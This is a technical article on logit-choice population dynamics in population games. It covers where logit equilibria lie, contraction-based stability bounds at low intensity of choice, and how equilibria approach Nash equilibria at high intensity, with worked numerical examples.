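# Logit-choice population dynamics at low and high selection intensity: where the equilibria go and when they are stable

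## The logit update rule and its fixed points

Logit-choice population dynamics model how behaviour changes in a large group whose members from time to time choose again among a few options. The payoff of each option depends on how many others have picked it, and members are more likely to pick options with higher payoffs. A number called the intensity of choice sets how strongly payoffs influence their choices. At zero they choose at random, and in the limit as it grows without bound they always choose the option with the highest payoff. Economists use these models for markets in which traders switch between forecasting methods, and transport researchers use close relatives of them for drivers who pick a route each morning.

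A population is at a fixed point when its shares no longer change. The intensity of choice determines where the fixed points lie. Whether the population settles at one also depends on how many members revise at the same time.

### Population games and Nash equilibrium

A population game has a very large number of agents, each too small to matter alone, and a finite list of n strategies. The population state x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists the share of agents who play each strategy, so its entries are non-negative and sum to 1. The set of all such states is the simplex, which is a line segment for two strategies and a triangle for three. In state x, strategy i earns the payoff πᵢ(x). Sandholm's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* sets out the standard case, in which agents meet in random pairs and an agent who plays i against j receives the entry Aᵢⱼ of a matrix A. The expected payoffs then form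 the vector π(x) = Ax. Payoffs need not be linear in the shares. On a road network, for example, a route's payoff is minus its delay, and delay typically rises faster and faster as traffic grows.

A best response to the state x is a strategy with the highest payoff in that state. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which every strategy in use is a best response, so no agent gains by switching alone.

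Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, give an example with both strict and mixed equilibria. Its two strategies have payoffs π₁ = x₁ and π₂ = 2x₂, like two technical standards that are each worth more the more people use them, with the second twice as good as the first. The game has three Nash equilibria: everyone uses standard 1, everyone uses standard 2, or two thirds use standard 1 and both standards earn 2/3. The first two are strict equilibria, meaning that the whole population plays one strategy and that strategy earns strictly more than every alternative. The third is a mixed equilibrium, meaning that more than one strategy is in use, and the strategies in use must earn the same payoff.

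Regularity is a weaker condition than strictness. A Nash equilibrium is regular if the unused strategies earn strictly less than the used ones and the payoff equations for the used ones have a locally unique solution. All three equilibria of the standards game are regular. If standard 2 instead earned zero whatever its share, universal use of standard 2 would still be a Nash equilibrium, since a lone deviator to standard 1 would also earn zero, but the tie would make it neither strict nor regular. In a game with several populations, such as buyers and sellers, each population has its own list of shares, and in a strict equilibrium all members of a population play the same strategy.

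### The logit choice function

An agent who revises under the logit choice function picks strategy i with probability

exp(βπᵢ) / [exp(βπ₁) + … + exp(βπₙ)],

where β ≥ 0 is the intensity of choice. Another name for the function is softmax, and softmax(βπ(x)) denotes the whole list of probabilities in state x.

Take two strategies that pay 3 and 2. At β = 0 both exponentials equal 1, and each strategy gets probability one half. At β = 1 the exponentials are about 20.1 and 7.4, so an agent picks the better strategy with probability 0.731. At β = 5 that probability is 0.993, and only about one reviser in 150 takes the worse option. Payoffs of 103 and 102 would give exactly the same figures, because a constant that enters every payoff cancels from the ratio. What remains is a relation between odds and payoff differences:

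ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = β(πᵢ − πⱼ).

The right-hand side has to be a pure number, so β has units of one over payoff. If payoffs are in dollars, β is measured per dollar, and switching to cents divides its value by 100 without changing anyone's behaviour. For the same reason, *Strategic control for a Boltzmann like decision-making model* (2024) can remove β from its equations by multiplying the payoff terms by it. Whether a value of β is high therefore depends on the payoff differences. An intensity of 5 per dollar is high if two options differ by a dollar, but if they differ by one cent, an agent picks the better one with probability only 0.512. Sandholm likewise states that choices at high intensity are nearly always optimal provided that the best payoff is not too close to the second best. When several strategies tie for best, the logit rule splits the probability equally among them in the high-intensity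 limit.

### Two derivations

The exponential form can look arbitrary, and two quite different stories about individual agents lead to it.

In one, agents always choose what is best for them, but an observer cannot see everything they care about. An agent values strategy i at πᵢ + εᵢ/β, where the shocks εᵢ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with cumulative probability exp(−e^(−z)). Strategy i wins if its total exceeds every other. Given a shock of size z to strategy i, the shock to strategy j must stay below z + β(πᵢ − πⱼ). Multiplying those probabilities together and integrating over z leaves

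∫ e^(−z) exp(−S e^(−z)) dz = 1/S, with S = Σⱼ exp(β(πⱼ − πᵢ)),

and 1/S is the logit probability. A high β means small shocks: their standard deviation is about 1.28/β.

The other story has no hidden tastes. The agent chooses the probabilities themselves, so as to maximise expected payoff plus 1/β times entropy:

Σᵢ pᵢπᵢ − (1/β) Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is zero when one option has probability 1 and greatest when all are equal. At the maximum of the objective, πᵢ − (1/β)(ln pᵢ + 1) is the same for every i, and solving for pᵢ gives the logit formula again. The objective is strictly concave, so this maximum is unique. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, interpret the entropy term as the effort needed to avoid mistakes, measured by the resulting reduction in entropy. On that reading, 1/β is the weight given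 to this effort relative to payoff.

The two stories imply identical choice frequencies, so data on choices alone cannot separate them. The choice of the Gumbel distribution, however, does matter. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that models with random payoff shocks can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any finite game, even under strong restrictions on the shocks. The logit model is more restrictive because it fixes the shape of the shock distribution and leaves one parameter free.

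### Origins and names

Game theorists took the logit rule from statistical work on discrete choice, especially Daniel McFadden's in the 1970s. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, placed players on a lattice where each interacts with a finite set of neighbours. In the version that later writers adopted, one randomly chosen player at a time revises by the logit rule. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, used a static model in which players choose noisily and assume that everybody else does too. A quantal response equilibrium is a fixed point of that process. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe the concept as a generalisation of Nash equilibrium in which payoffs contain random elements that never vanish. Sandholm credits the differential equation below to Drew Fudenberg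 and David Levine's 1998 work.

Hommes and Brock (1997) popularized the phrase "intensity of choice" in economic dynamics with *A Rational Route to Randomness*. They modelled a farm-style market in which producers must forecast the price before they produce. A producer can pay for a perfect forecast or use the last observed price for free, and switches between the two according to recent profits. Hommes (2005) reviews the model in *Heterogeneous Agent Models* and explains that β measures how fast producers switch: at β = 0 producers stay evenly split between the two methods, and at β = ∞ they all use whichever did better last period. *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* traces the phrase back to McFadden in 1974 and to Charles Manski and McFadden in 1981.

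The same quantity has other names. Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, call β the rationality level, *Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change* (2026) uses "precision parameter", and *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) refers to the accuracy of choices. In physics, β corresponds to the inverse temperature. Sandholm, like Cianfanelli and Como, uses the reciprocal, the noise level η = 1/β, so the small-noise limit is the high-intensity limit. The parameter's position in the exponent is a safer guide than its name. In *Pulse in collapse* (2023), for example, the "noise parameter" multiplies the payoffs, so raising it makes choices less noisy.

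### From individual choices to the population

Suppose that in each period a fraction α of the population, drawn evenly from all strategies, reconsiders. The revisers choose by the logit rule on the basis of current payoffs, and everyone else carries on as before. The next state is then

x(t+1) = (1−α)x(t) + α·softmax(βπ(x(t))).

All agents revise at once when α = 1, as in the market model of Hommes and Brock, and one in ten revises when α = 0.1. In traffic research, the idea that many people repeat yesterday's choice goes back to a 1956 monograph by Martin Beckmann and colleagues. Cantarella and Watling model drivers' habits in the same way in *A General Stochastic Process for Day-to-Day Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, where they call it exponential smoothing.

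When α is small the state moves in small steps, and its path comes close to that of a differential equation. Let one unit of time be the 1/α periods in which an agent expects to revise once. During a short stretch dt, a share dt of the population revises. Of these, a fraction xᵢ leave strategy i and a fraction softmaxᵢ(βπ(x)) arrive at it (some of them the same people). The net change gives

x' = softmax(βπ(x)) − x,

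usually called the logit dynamic. The discrete update is what a computer would calculate if it solved this equation by Euler's method with steps of length α. Cantarella and Watling (2016), in *Modelling road traffic assignment as a day-to-day dynamic, deterministic process*, make the passage in both directions. For a finite population, in which chance decides who revises and what they pick, the textbook chapter *Mean Dynamics* lists three conditions for the differential equation to be a good guide: many agents, a finite span of time and a low probability of revision.

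Under the logit rule, agents can adopt a strategy that nobody currently plays, which is impossible under imitation because agents only copy others. *Pulse in collapse* uses a mixture of the two rules that weights each strategy's exponential by the strategy's current share. Every state in which all agents play the same strategy is therefore a fixed point of the mixed rule, however bad the strategy. No such state is a fixed point of the pure logit rule for finite β, because some revising agents always choose another strategy.

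### Fixed points

A state x is a fixed point of the update if x = (1−α)x + α·softmax(βπ(x)). Subtract (1−α)x from both sides and divide by α, and the condition becomes

x = softmax(βπ(x)).

This condition does not depend on the revision share, and setting x' = 0 in the differential equation gives the same one. A state that satisfies it is a logit equilibrium. For players in a game, it is the logit form of McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium. At least one logit equilibrium exists when payoffs are continuous, because softmax(βπ(x)) then maps the simplex continuously into itself and so has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

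α does not move the equilibria here because a low α only delays people's updates. Inertia does move them when it is part of the payoffs, as in *Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change*, where a player incurs a fixed penalty each time they depart from the inherited action.

In a logit equilibrium the odds relation holds for the shares themselves: ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = β(πᵢ(x) − πⱼ(x)) for every pair of strategies. Every strategy therefore has a positive share, and strategies that earn more have larger shares. In a Nash equilibrium that uses every strategy, all payoffs are equal, so the odds relation can hold only if all shares are equal too. At any finite β, then, only this uniform state can be both a logit equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium. Logit equilibria can at most approach other Nash equilibria as β grows.

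For two strategies the condition is a single equation, x₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−βg(x₁))), where g is the payoff of strategy 1 minus that of strategy 2. If g is constant, the equation gives x₁ directly. Otherwise x₁ appears both inside and outside the exponential, and ordinary algebra cannot isolate it. Gavin and colleagues express the solutions through the r-Lambert function, defined as the solution y of yeʸ + ry = z, and use its known properties to count them, which Brouwer's theorem does not do. They show that a coordination game can have one logit equilibrium or three, depending on β.

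In the standards game g(x₁) = 3x₁ − 2, and at β = 1 the only solution is x₁ ≈ 0.196. This state, in which about a fifth of the population uses the inferior standard, is not one of the three Nash equilibria. Starting from an even split, the share of standard 1 falls to 0.378, 0.296, 0.247 and 0.221 in the first four periods under full revision, and to 0.439, 0.387, 0.344 and 0.310 with α = 1/2. Both sequences approach 0.196, the second more slowly.

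### Stability in discrete and in continuous time

Here, a fixed point is stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it. The usual test linearizes the dynamics near the point. Let λ denote the eigenvalues of the derivative of softmax(βπ(x)) with respect to x at the fixed point. For π(x) = Ax, that derivative is β(diag(x) − xxᵀ)A, where diag(x) is the diagonal matrix of the shares.

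For the discrete update the corresponding eigenvalues are

1 + α(λ − 1).

The eigenvalues λ are called multipliers because a small displacement along an eigenvector is multiplied by the corresponding λ every period. The fixed point is stable if every multiplier has modulus below 1 and unstable if any has modulus above 1. For the differential equation, the eigenvalues are λ − 1, so displacements grow or shrink like exp((λ − 1)t), and the point is stable if every λ − 1 has a negative real part. The linear test is inconclusive if the largest modulus is exactly 1 or, for the differential equation, if the largest real part is exactly 0.

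The two tests can disagree. Take two equally good roads, each of which becomes less attractive as it fills: π₁ = 1 − x₁ and π₂ = 1 − x₂. The even split is a logit equilibrium at every β, and there λ = −β/2. The differential equation has the eigenvalue −1 − β/2, which is negative, so in continuous time the even split is stable whatever the intensity. The multiplier of the discrete update is 1 − α(1 + β/2). At β = 4 it equals −2 if all drivers revise every day and −1/2 if half of them do. Starting with 51 per cent of drivers on road 1, the update produces these shares:

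| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.510 | 0.480 | 0.540 | 0.421 | 0.653 |
| α = 1/2 | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.501 |

When all drivers revise each day, they all respond to one road having been slightly emptier, and together they overcrowd it the next day. In continuous time, payoffs adjust as drivers switch, so this overshoot cannot occur. The even split is stable under the discrete update as long as β < 4/α − 2. This bound is 2 when all drivers revise, 6 when half do, and 38 when a tenth do.

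Cantarella and Watling derived the general relation for a traffic model in which the slowly adjusting quantity is the travel cost that drivers expect, and the same algebra applies here. The discrete update is stable when every λ lies inside a circle in the complex plane with centre 1 − 1/α and radius 1/α. The circle always touches the vertical line through 1 from the left. As α shrinks, the circle grows to fill the half-plane to the left of that line, which is the stability region of the differential equation. If some λ has a real part above 1, the point is unstable for every α. If all the real parts are below 1, the point is stable for every α smaller than the least value of 2(1 − Re λ)/|1 − λ|² over the eigenvalues. Continuous-time results call for caution with other learning rules too. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) compares several discrete-time models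 that share one differential equation, the replicator equation of imitation, and finds that some of them lose stability and become chaotic at an equilibrium that is stable under the differential equation.

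## Low intensity: the population approaches uniform mixing

At zero intensity (β = 0), the only logit equilibrium is the uniform state u, in which each of the n strategies has share 1/n. For small positive β, a population game still has only one logit equilibrium. It lies close to u, and the population converges to it from any starting point.

### Why every fixed point goes to the uniform state

Payoffs are continuous on the simplex, so the gap between the best and the worst payoff never exceeds some number D. Dividing the top and bottom of the logit formula by exp(βπᵢ) gives

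pᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ exp(β(πⱼ − πᵢ)).

The term with j = i equals 1, and each of the other n − 1 terms lies between e^(−βD) and e^(βD). In any logit equilibrium, therefore,

1/(1 + (n−1)e^(βD)) ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1/(1 + (n−1)e^(−βD)).

Both ends go to 1/n as β goes to 0, so every logit equilibrium is near u at low intensity, however many the game has at high intensity. In the standards game (π₁ = x₁ and π₂ = 2x₂), the payoffs differ by at most 2, so at β = 0.2 every logit equilibrium has x₁ between 0.401 and 0.599.

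With several populations, the argument applies to each separately. If buyers choose between two options and sellers among four, the share of buyers choosing each option approaches one half, and the share of sellers choosing each option approaches one quarter. The limit depends only on the list of strategies, so listing the same strategy twice changes the limit.

### Which strategies gain first

For a small number s, exp(s) is about 1 + s. The numerator of the logit formula is therefore about 1 + βπᵢ and the denominator about n(1 + βπ̄), where π̄ is the plain average of the n payoffs. Their ratio is (1/n)(1 + β(πᵢ − π̄)), with an error of order β². These are payoffs at the unknown equilibrium x. But x differs from u only by an amount of order β, so with smooth payoffs one can use π(u) instead at the cost of another error of order β². The result is

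xᵢ ≈ 1/n + (β/n)(πᵢ(u) − π̄(u)).

The strategies that do best against the uniformly mixed population u gain first. For π(x) = Ax, the payoff πᵢ(u) is the average of row i of A.

In the standards game, the payoffs at the even split are 0.5 and 1, with average 0.75. At β = 0.2 the formula gives x₁ ≈ 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.25) = 0.475, and the exact solution is 0.471. The difference comes from feedback. Once standard 2 has more than half of the users, it is worth more than it was at the even split, so a few more people adopt it. The error is of order β², so halving β cuts it to about a quarter. At β = 1 the approximation is no longer useful.

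| β | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ from the formula | 0.4875 | 0.4750 | 0.4375 | 0.3750 |
| x₁ exactly | 0.4865 | 0.4706 | 0.4021 | 0.1958 |

A strategy can do well against a uniform mix without being part of any Nash equilibrium. Take three strategies with payoffs π₁ = 9x₃, π₂ = x₁ + x₂ and π₃ = −x₃. Strategy 3 always earns exactly 1 less than strategy 2, so no Nash equilibrium uses it. Without strategy 3, strategy 1 earns 0 and strategy 2 earns 1, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to play strategy 2. Yet the payoffs at the uniform state are 3, 2/3 and −1/3, and at β = 0.1 the logit equilibrium is (0.388, 0.321, 0.291), with strategy 2 below a third. At this intensity many agents still play strategy 3, and strategy 1 does very well against them.

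The same comparison appears in the Moran process, a quite different model in which a finite population changes by one birth and one death at a time and individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. Suppose strategy A earns a against A and b against B, while strategy B earns c against A and d against B. In a large population where payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, a lone A in a population of B is more likely to take over than a lone B in a population of A if a + b > c + d (Sample and Allen, 2016, *The limits of weak selection and large population size*). Dividing both sides by two shows that this is equivalent to A earning more than B against an even mix of the two.

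### Why the population gets there from every start

The expansion locates the equilibrium, and a contraction argument shows when the population reaches it. A contraction is a map that brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting state. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) proves that the full-revision map, x → softmax(βAx), is a contraction if β times a suitable norm of the payoff matrix is below 2. The proof multiplies the sensitivity of choices to payoffs by the sensitivity of payoffs to the state.

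Start with choices. If p = softmax(z), raising zⱼ slightly changes pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when i = j and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise. In matrix form the derivative is

Diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, with lengths measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. Since the matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, the norm is the largest value of vᵀ(Diag(p) − ppᵀ)v over vectors v of length 1. Written out, this expression is

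Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ)²,

which is the variance of the entry vᵢ when i is drawn with probabilities p. A quantity confined to an interval of width R has a variance of at most R²/4. For a vector of length 1, the squared gap between two entries is at most 2, because (vᵢ − vⱼ)² ≤ 2(vᵢ² + vⱼ²). The variance, and with it the norm, is therefore at most 1/2. The extreme case is a population split evenly between two strategies whose payoffs move in opposite directions.

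If the state changes by h, the entries of h sum to zero because the population shares always sum to one. The payoffs change by Ah, but only the differences between the entries of Ah matter, since adding a constant to every payoff leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Let C = I − 11ᵀ/n, the matrix that subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries. Then only CAC, the centred part of A, affects behaviour, and the payoffs measured relative to their mean change by at most ‖CAC‖‖h‖.

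The derivative of the full-revision map therefore stretches any feasible change h by at most

q = (β/2)‖CAC‖.

The straight line between any two states stays inside the simplex, so we can integrate the map's derivative along it to show that the map multiplies the distance between them by at most q. If q < 1, or equivalently β‖CAC‖ < 2, there is exactly one logit equilibrium, and the population converges to it from every initial state. Since β‖CAC‖ has no units, we can also use it to define "low intensity".

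In the standards game, a shift of h = (1, −1) changes the payoffs by (1, −2), and subtracting the mean of −0.5 leaves (1.5, −1.5). Hence ‖CAC‖ = 1.5, and the condition holds for β < 4/3. Fixed advantages, such as a constant subsidy for one standard, do not change this bound because they do not affect how payoffs respond to the state. For nonlinear payoffs, the same steps work with the derivative of π in place of A and the largest value of the norm over the simplex in place of the single norm.

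Wang extends the result to several populations, each with its own intensity. The constant is still 2, regardless of the number of populations. Each population's choices depend directly only on its own payoffs, so the derivative of the choice rule is block diagonal, and each block has norm at most 1/2.

### The older constant

Much earlier work had 1 where Wang has 2. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, bounded the norm of the softmax derivative by 1. Their proof drops the subtracted square from the variance above and then replaces the largest probability by 1. Each step is valid, but together they give a larger bound than necessary, because when one probability is close to 1, the subtracted square cancels nearly all of the other term. Agents who almost all choose the same strategy hardly respond to a small payoff change. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*,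 lists nine papers that use 1, including Gao and Pavel's, and proves that 1/2 is the best possible constant in every ℓₚ norm. Wang calls the 1/2 classical and presents the global stability theorem as new.

With the older constant and the unprojected matrix, the condition is β‖A‖ < 1, which holds in the standards game only for β < 0.5. Projection can improve the condition more than the factor of two does. Suppose that every agent, whichever standard they use, also receives a benefit of 10x₁. This changes neither the agents' choices nor ‖CAC‖, but it raises ‖A‖ from 2 to 14.9, so the older condition becomes β < 0.067. Projection helps less when the matrix has no such common component. In Wang's numerical comparison of random Gaussian matrices with 32 strategies, nearly all of the improvement came from the factor of two.

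A proof that uses only these two norms cannot raise the constant above 2, because in one symmetric two-strategy game new equilibria appear as soon as β‖CAC‖ exceeds 2.

### How fast the population converges

Under full revision, the distance to the equilibrium x* after t periods is at most qᵗ times the initial distance. If only a share α revises, the remaining 1 − α carry over their old distance unchanged, and the factor per period becomes

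(1 − α) + αq = 1 − α(1 − q).

In continuous time, the −x term in the logit dynamic shrinks distances at rate 1, and the choice term can offset at most q of that rate. The distance at time t is therefore at most e^(−(1−q)t) times its initial value. The discrete bound approaches this one as α goes to 0, with 1/α periods per unit of time.

For the standards game at β = 0.2, q is 0.15, so three periods of full revision remove at least 99 per cent of any initial distance. With α = 0.1, the factor is 0.915 and the same reduction takes at most 52 periods. These are worst-case rates, and convergence can be faster. At β = 1, for example, the bound gives q = 0.75, but on the previous section's path from the even split, the distance to 0.196 is multiplied by 0.60, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.49 in successive periods.

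Wang also gives an error estimate that does not require knowing x*. Under full revision, the distance to the equilibrium is at most the length of the next step divided by 1 − q. From the even split at β = 0.2, the next step takes x₁ from 0.5 to 0.4750, so the equilibrium share must lie within 0.0250/0.85 = 0.0294 of one half. The actual distance is also 0.0294 to three significant figures.

Nair applies softmax's Lipschitz constant of 1/2 to a two-player zero-sum game in which one player responds to the other's logit response. Each round applies softmax twice, so the contraction factor under full revision is (β‖A‖/2)². The theorem states the same factor for every revision share α, which is wrong when α < 1. For example, if all payoffs are zero, the stated factor is zero, but a player with α = 1/10 keeps nine tenths of the distance to equilibrium after each round. The correct factor is 1 −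 α(1 − β²‖A‖²/4), and the correction does not change the range of β for which the iteration converges.

### The general high-noise theorem

Before Wang's result, Cianfanelli and Como proved a less precise one for a wider class of payoffs. They showed that for every population game with sufficiently smooth payoffs and any finite number of populations, the continuous-time logit dynamic has a globally exponentially stable logit equilibrium when the noise η = 1/β is above some threshold. As η grows, this equilibrium approaches equal shares of all strategies within each population.

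The proof measures distance by the sum of the absolute differences in shares. On its own, the term −x brings any two solutions together at rate 1. All derivatives of the choice term contain the factor 1/η, so when the noise is high enough, the choice term offsets at most half of that rate, and solutions approach each other at least as fast as e^(−t/2). The theorem covers every game but gives no estimate of how much noise a particular game needs.

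They also point to a second proof that does give a number. It uses passivity, a form of energy accounting from control theory. As Park and Leonard (2023), in *Learning with Delayed Payoffs in Population Games using Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization*, set it out, one can assign to the logit dynamic a non-negative stored quantity S whose rate of change is at most

x'·π' − η‖x'‖²,

where primes denote rates of change over time. If payoffs never change more than M times as fast as the state, the first term is at most M‖x'‖², and S changes at a rate of at most (M − η)‖x'‖². When η > M, S keeps falling for as long as the state moves, so the movement must die out. In terms of intensity the condition is βM < 1, which is stricter than Wang's.

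However, passivity has an advantage in congestion-like games, called contractive games, where the strategies that gain users lose payoff, on balance, relative to the others. In these games, the term x'·π' is never positive, so the logit equilibrium is globally stable in continuous time at every noise level.

Heavy noise can stabilise a population that reacts to outdated information. Park and Leonard simulate two groups of drivers who each choose among three routes based on congestion one time unit earlier. At η = 0.1 the shares oscillate. At η = 4.5 they settle, but far from the Nash equilibrium, which puts 1/9 of each group on the middle route. Solving the logit condition for their payoffs at η = 4.5 gives that route a share of 0.31, just below the 1/3 it would have under uniform mixing.

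### How far beyond the bounds stability can last

Each of these conditions is sufficient but not necessary. The table compares them for the standards game and for the two equally good roads of the previous section, where π₁ = 1 − x₁ and π₂ = 1 − x₂.

| Condition | Standards game | Two roads |
|---|---|---|
| Older constant, β‖A‖ < 1 | β < 0.50 | β < 1 |
| Passivity, βM < 1 (continuous time) | β < 0.63 | β < 1 |
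| Wang, β‖CAC‖ < 2 | β < 1.33 | β < 2 |
| Actual range of global stability in continuous time | β < 3.11 | every β |

The standards game has a single logit equilibrium up to more than twice Wang's bound. Its full-revision map is increasing in x₁, so the population moves towards that equilibrium without overshooting, and the range 3.11 also holds for every revision share. On the two roads, Wang's bound equals the limit of stability under full revision found in the previous section, but the even split remains the only equilibrium above it.

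Much of the gap arises because the norm does not depend on the direction of feedback. For symmetric payoff matrices, Wang proves uniqueness under a weaker condition that replaces the norm with the largest eigenvalue of CAC on changes that sum to zero. For the roads, this eigenvalue is −1, so the condition holds at every β. In the standards game it is 1.5, which leaves the condition unchanged.

Conditions based on norms are also too strict when influence among populations runs one way. Suppose that the first population's payoffs are constant, the second's depend only on the first, the third's only on the second, and so on. Under full revision, the first population reaches its equilibrium shares after one period, the second after two, and the whole chain settles at a unique equilibrium at any intensity, even if a strong influence makes the norm very large. Criteria that go back to the mathematician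 Roland Dobrushin cover this case. They add up the absolute size of each population's influence on the others, so they don't account for influences of opposite sign that cancel. Wang constructs networks of two-strategy populations in which the contraction factor is 1/2 for any number of populations, but a Dobrushin-type criterion fails when there are eight or more.

Cianfanelli and Como identify another class of games that is stable at every noise level in continuous time. In these games, each action is a combination of components, and the payoff from each component never rises as its weighted number of users grows. One example is a game in which drivers choose among parallel roads at each of several stages of a trip. Drivers may differ in how much they dislike congestion, as long as every driver can use every road. These games need not be contractive, so the passivity argument above does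 not cover the class.

### When the choice rule has built-in weights

Uniform mixing is a property of the plain logit rule, which treats all strategies alike when payoffs do not matter. Park and Leonard study a rule with a positive weight θᵢ for each strategy, where the weights sum to 1:

pᵢ = θᵢ exp(βπᵢ) / Σⱼ θⱼ exp(βπⱼ).

It results from maximising expected payoff minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from θ, a measure of how far the chosen probabilities depart from the weights. Equal weights give back the ordinary logit rule. When all payoffs are equal, or β = 0, agents choose with probabilities θ. The low-intensity limit is therefore θ, and the expansion becomes

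xᵢ ≈ θᵢ + βθᵢ(πᵢ(θ) − Σⱼ θⱼπⱼ(θ)).

The strategies that gain are now those that do better than average against the mix θ.

Suppose that in the standards game habit or a default setting gives standard 1 a weight of 0.8. At β = 0.2 its equilibrium share is 0.814, compared with 0.471 under equal weights. Although standard 1 is inferior, its share exceeds its weight because, when 80 per cent of users have it, its payoff is 0.8 and its rival's is only 0.4.

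A weight has the same effect as a payoff bonus of (1/β) ln θᵢ. This bonus grows without limit as β goes to 0, so the result is consistent with the theorem for fixed payoffs. Inside the exponential, the bonus is multiplied by β and becomes the constant ln θᵢ, so the contraction proof and the condition β‖CAC‖ < 2 hold unchanged. They fail if the weights change with the population. For example, the weights under the mixed rule in *Pulse in collapse* are the current shares, so every state is a fixed point at β = 0.

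## High intensity: which Nash equilibria are approached, and how fast

When the intensity β is high, a population game can have several logit equilibria, each close to a Nash equilibrium. As β grows, the distance between them may shrink exponentially, in proportion to 1/β, or more slowly than 1/β. Some Nash equilibria have no logit equilibrium near them when β is high.

### Why every limit is a Nash equilibrium

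Take a sequence of intensities that grows without bound, and a logit equilibrium x for each of them. The simplex is closed and bounded, so some subsequence of these equilibria converges to a state x*. Suppose that strategy i is not a best response in x*. Then some strategy j earns more there, say by 2d. Payoffs are continuous, so far enough along the subsequence j still earns at least d more than i, and the odds relation gives

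xᵢ = xⱼ exp(−β(πⱼ(x) − πᵢ(x))) ≤ exp(−βd).

The right-hand side goes to 0, so nobody plays i in x*. Every strategy played in x* is therefore a best response, so x* is a Nash equilibrium. With several populations, the same argument applies to each. McKelvey and Palfrey obtained this result for players in a game, and Cianfanelli and Como state it for population games.

Agents also lose little payoff when β is large but finite. Given the payoffs in a logit equilibrium, its shares maximise expected payoff plus entropy/β, so they do at least as well on this objective as playing the best strategy for certain, which has zero entropy. With n strategies, entropy is at most ln n, so the average payoff is at most (ln n)/β below the best payoff. For two strategies at β = 10, this bound is 0.069. A small payoff loss doesn't guarantee that the shares are close to a Nash equilibrium, however, because strategies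 only slightly worse than the best one can still have large shares.

### How ties can produce unequal mixtures

Logit equilibria can approach a Nash equilibrium with unequal shares, even though the logit rule splits revisers equally among strategies that tie for best. In the standards game (π₁ = x₁ and π₂ = 2x₂), they approach the mixed equilibrium as β grows. Two thirds of the population use standard 1 in that equilibrium, although half of the revisers there would pick each standard at any value of β.

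Logit equilibria approach a mixed Nash equilibrium without reaching the payoff tie. At β = 20 the nearby logit equilibrium has x₁ = 0.679, and standard 1 earns 0.0375 more than standard 2. Multiplying this gap by β gives 0.75, and e^0.75 = 2.12 is the ratio of 0.679 to 0.321. By the odds relation, β times the payoff gap between any two strategies that both stay in use tends to the logarithm of their equilibrium odds, so the gap shrinks like 1/β. Tied strategies would be chosen equally often in the limit if the state stayed fixed as β grew, but a logit equilibrium moves with β.

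### Three speeds

Near a strict equilibrium, let s be the equilibrium strategy and Δᵢ the amount by which strategy i earns less than s there. The proof above already shows that the other shares are exponentially small. Payoff differences therefore deviate from Δᵢ by so little that even β times the deviation goes to 0, and the odds relation becomes

xᵢ ≈ exp(−βΔᵢ).

The strategy with the smallest gap, Δ, accounts for most of the error. When everyone uses standard 1 in the standards game, Δ = 1. At β = 10, the formula gives standard 2 a population share of 0.0000454, and the exact share is 0.0000455. At the equilibrium where almost everyone uses standard 2, the gap is 2, and about two agents in a billion use standard 1 at the same β.

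Mixed equilibria attract logit equilibria much more slowly. Consider two strategies, write x for the share of strategy 1, and let its payoff advantage be m(x − p), so that p is the mixed equilibrium. The logit condition is

ln(x/(1−x)) = βm(x − p).

As x approaches p, the left-hand side tends to ln(p/(1−p)). Solving for x gives

x ≈ p + ln(p/(1−p))/(βm).

In the Hawk–Dove game, a standard example, two agents contest a prize worth 2. A Hawk takes the prize when it meets a Dove, two Doves share it, and two Hawks fight until one wins it and the other is injured, with a payoff of −8. Hawks then earn 4(0.25 − x) more than Doves, where x is the share of Hawks, so a quarter of the population are Hawks in the Nash equilibrium. Here m = −4, so at β = 10 the formula gives 0.25 + 1.0986/40 = 0.277. The exact share is 0.274. Replacing βm by βm − 1/(p(1−p)) accounts for the slope of the left-hand side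 and removes most of the difference.

In both games the more common strategy has to earn slightly more. Doves earn more when there are more Hawks than in equilibrium, so the error shifts the Hawk–Dove population towards an even split. A standard earns more when more people use it, so the error shifts the mixed equilibrium of the standards game away from an even split, and x₁ approaches 2/3 from above. If p = 1/2, the mixed state is a logit equilibrium at every β, so there is no error.

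The slowest case arises when the losing strategy does worse only while people still play it. Suppose that strategy 1 earns c(1 − x₁) more than strategy 2. Strategy 1 weakly dominates strategy 2, meaning that it never earns less and sometimes earns more. When everyone plays strategy 1 the two tie, so this Nash equilibrium is not strict. Let y be the share that still plays strategy 2. The logit condition is

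ln((1−y)/y) = βcy.

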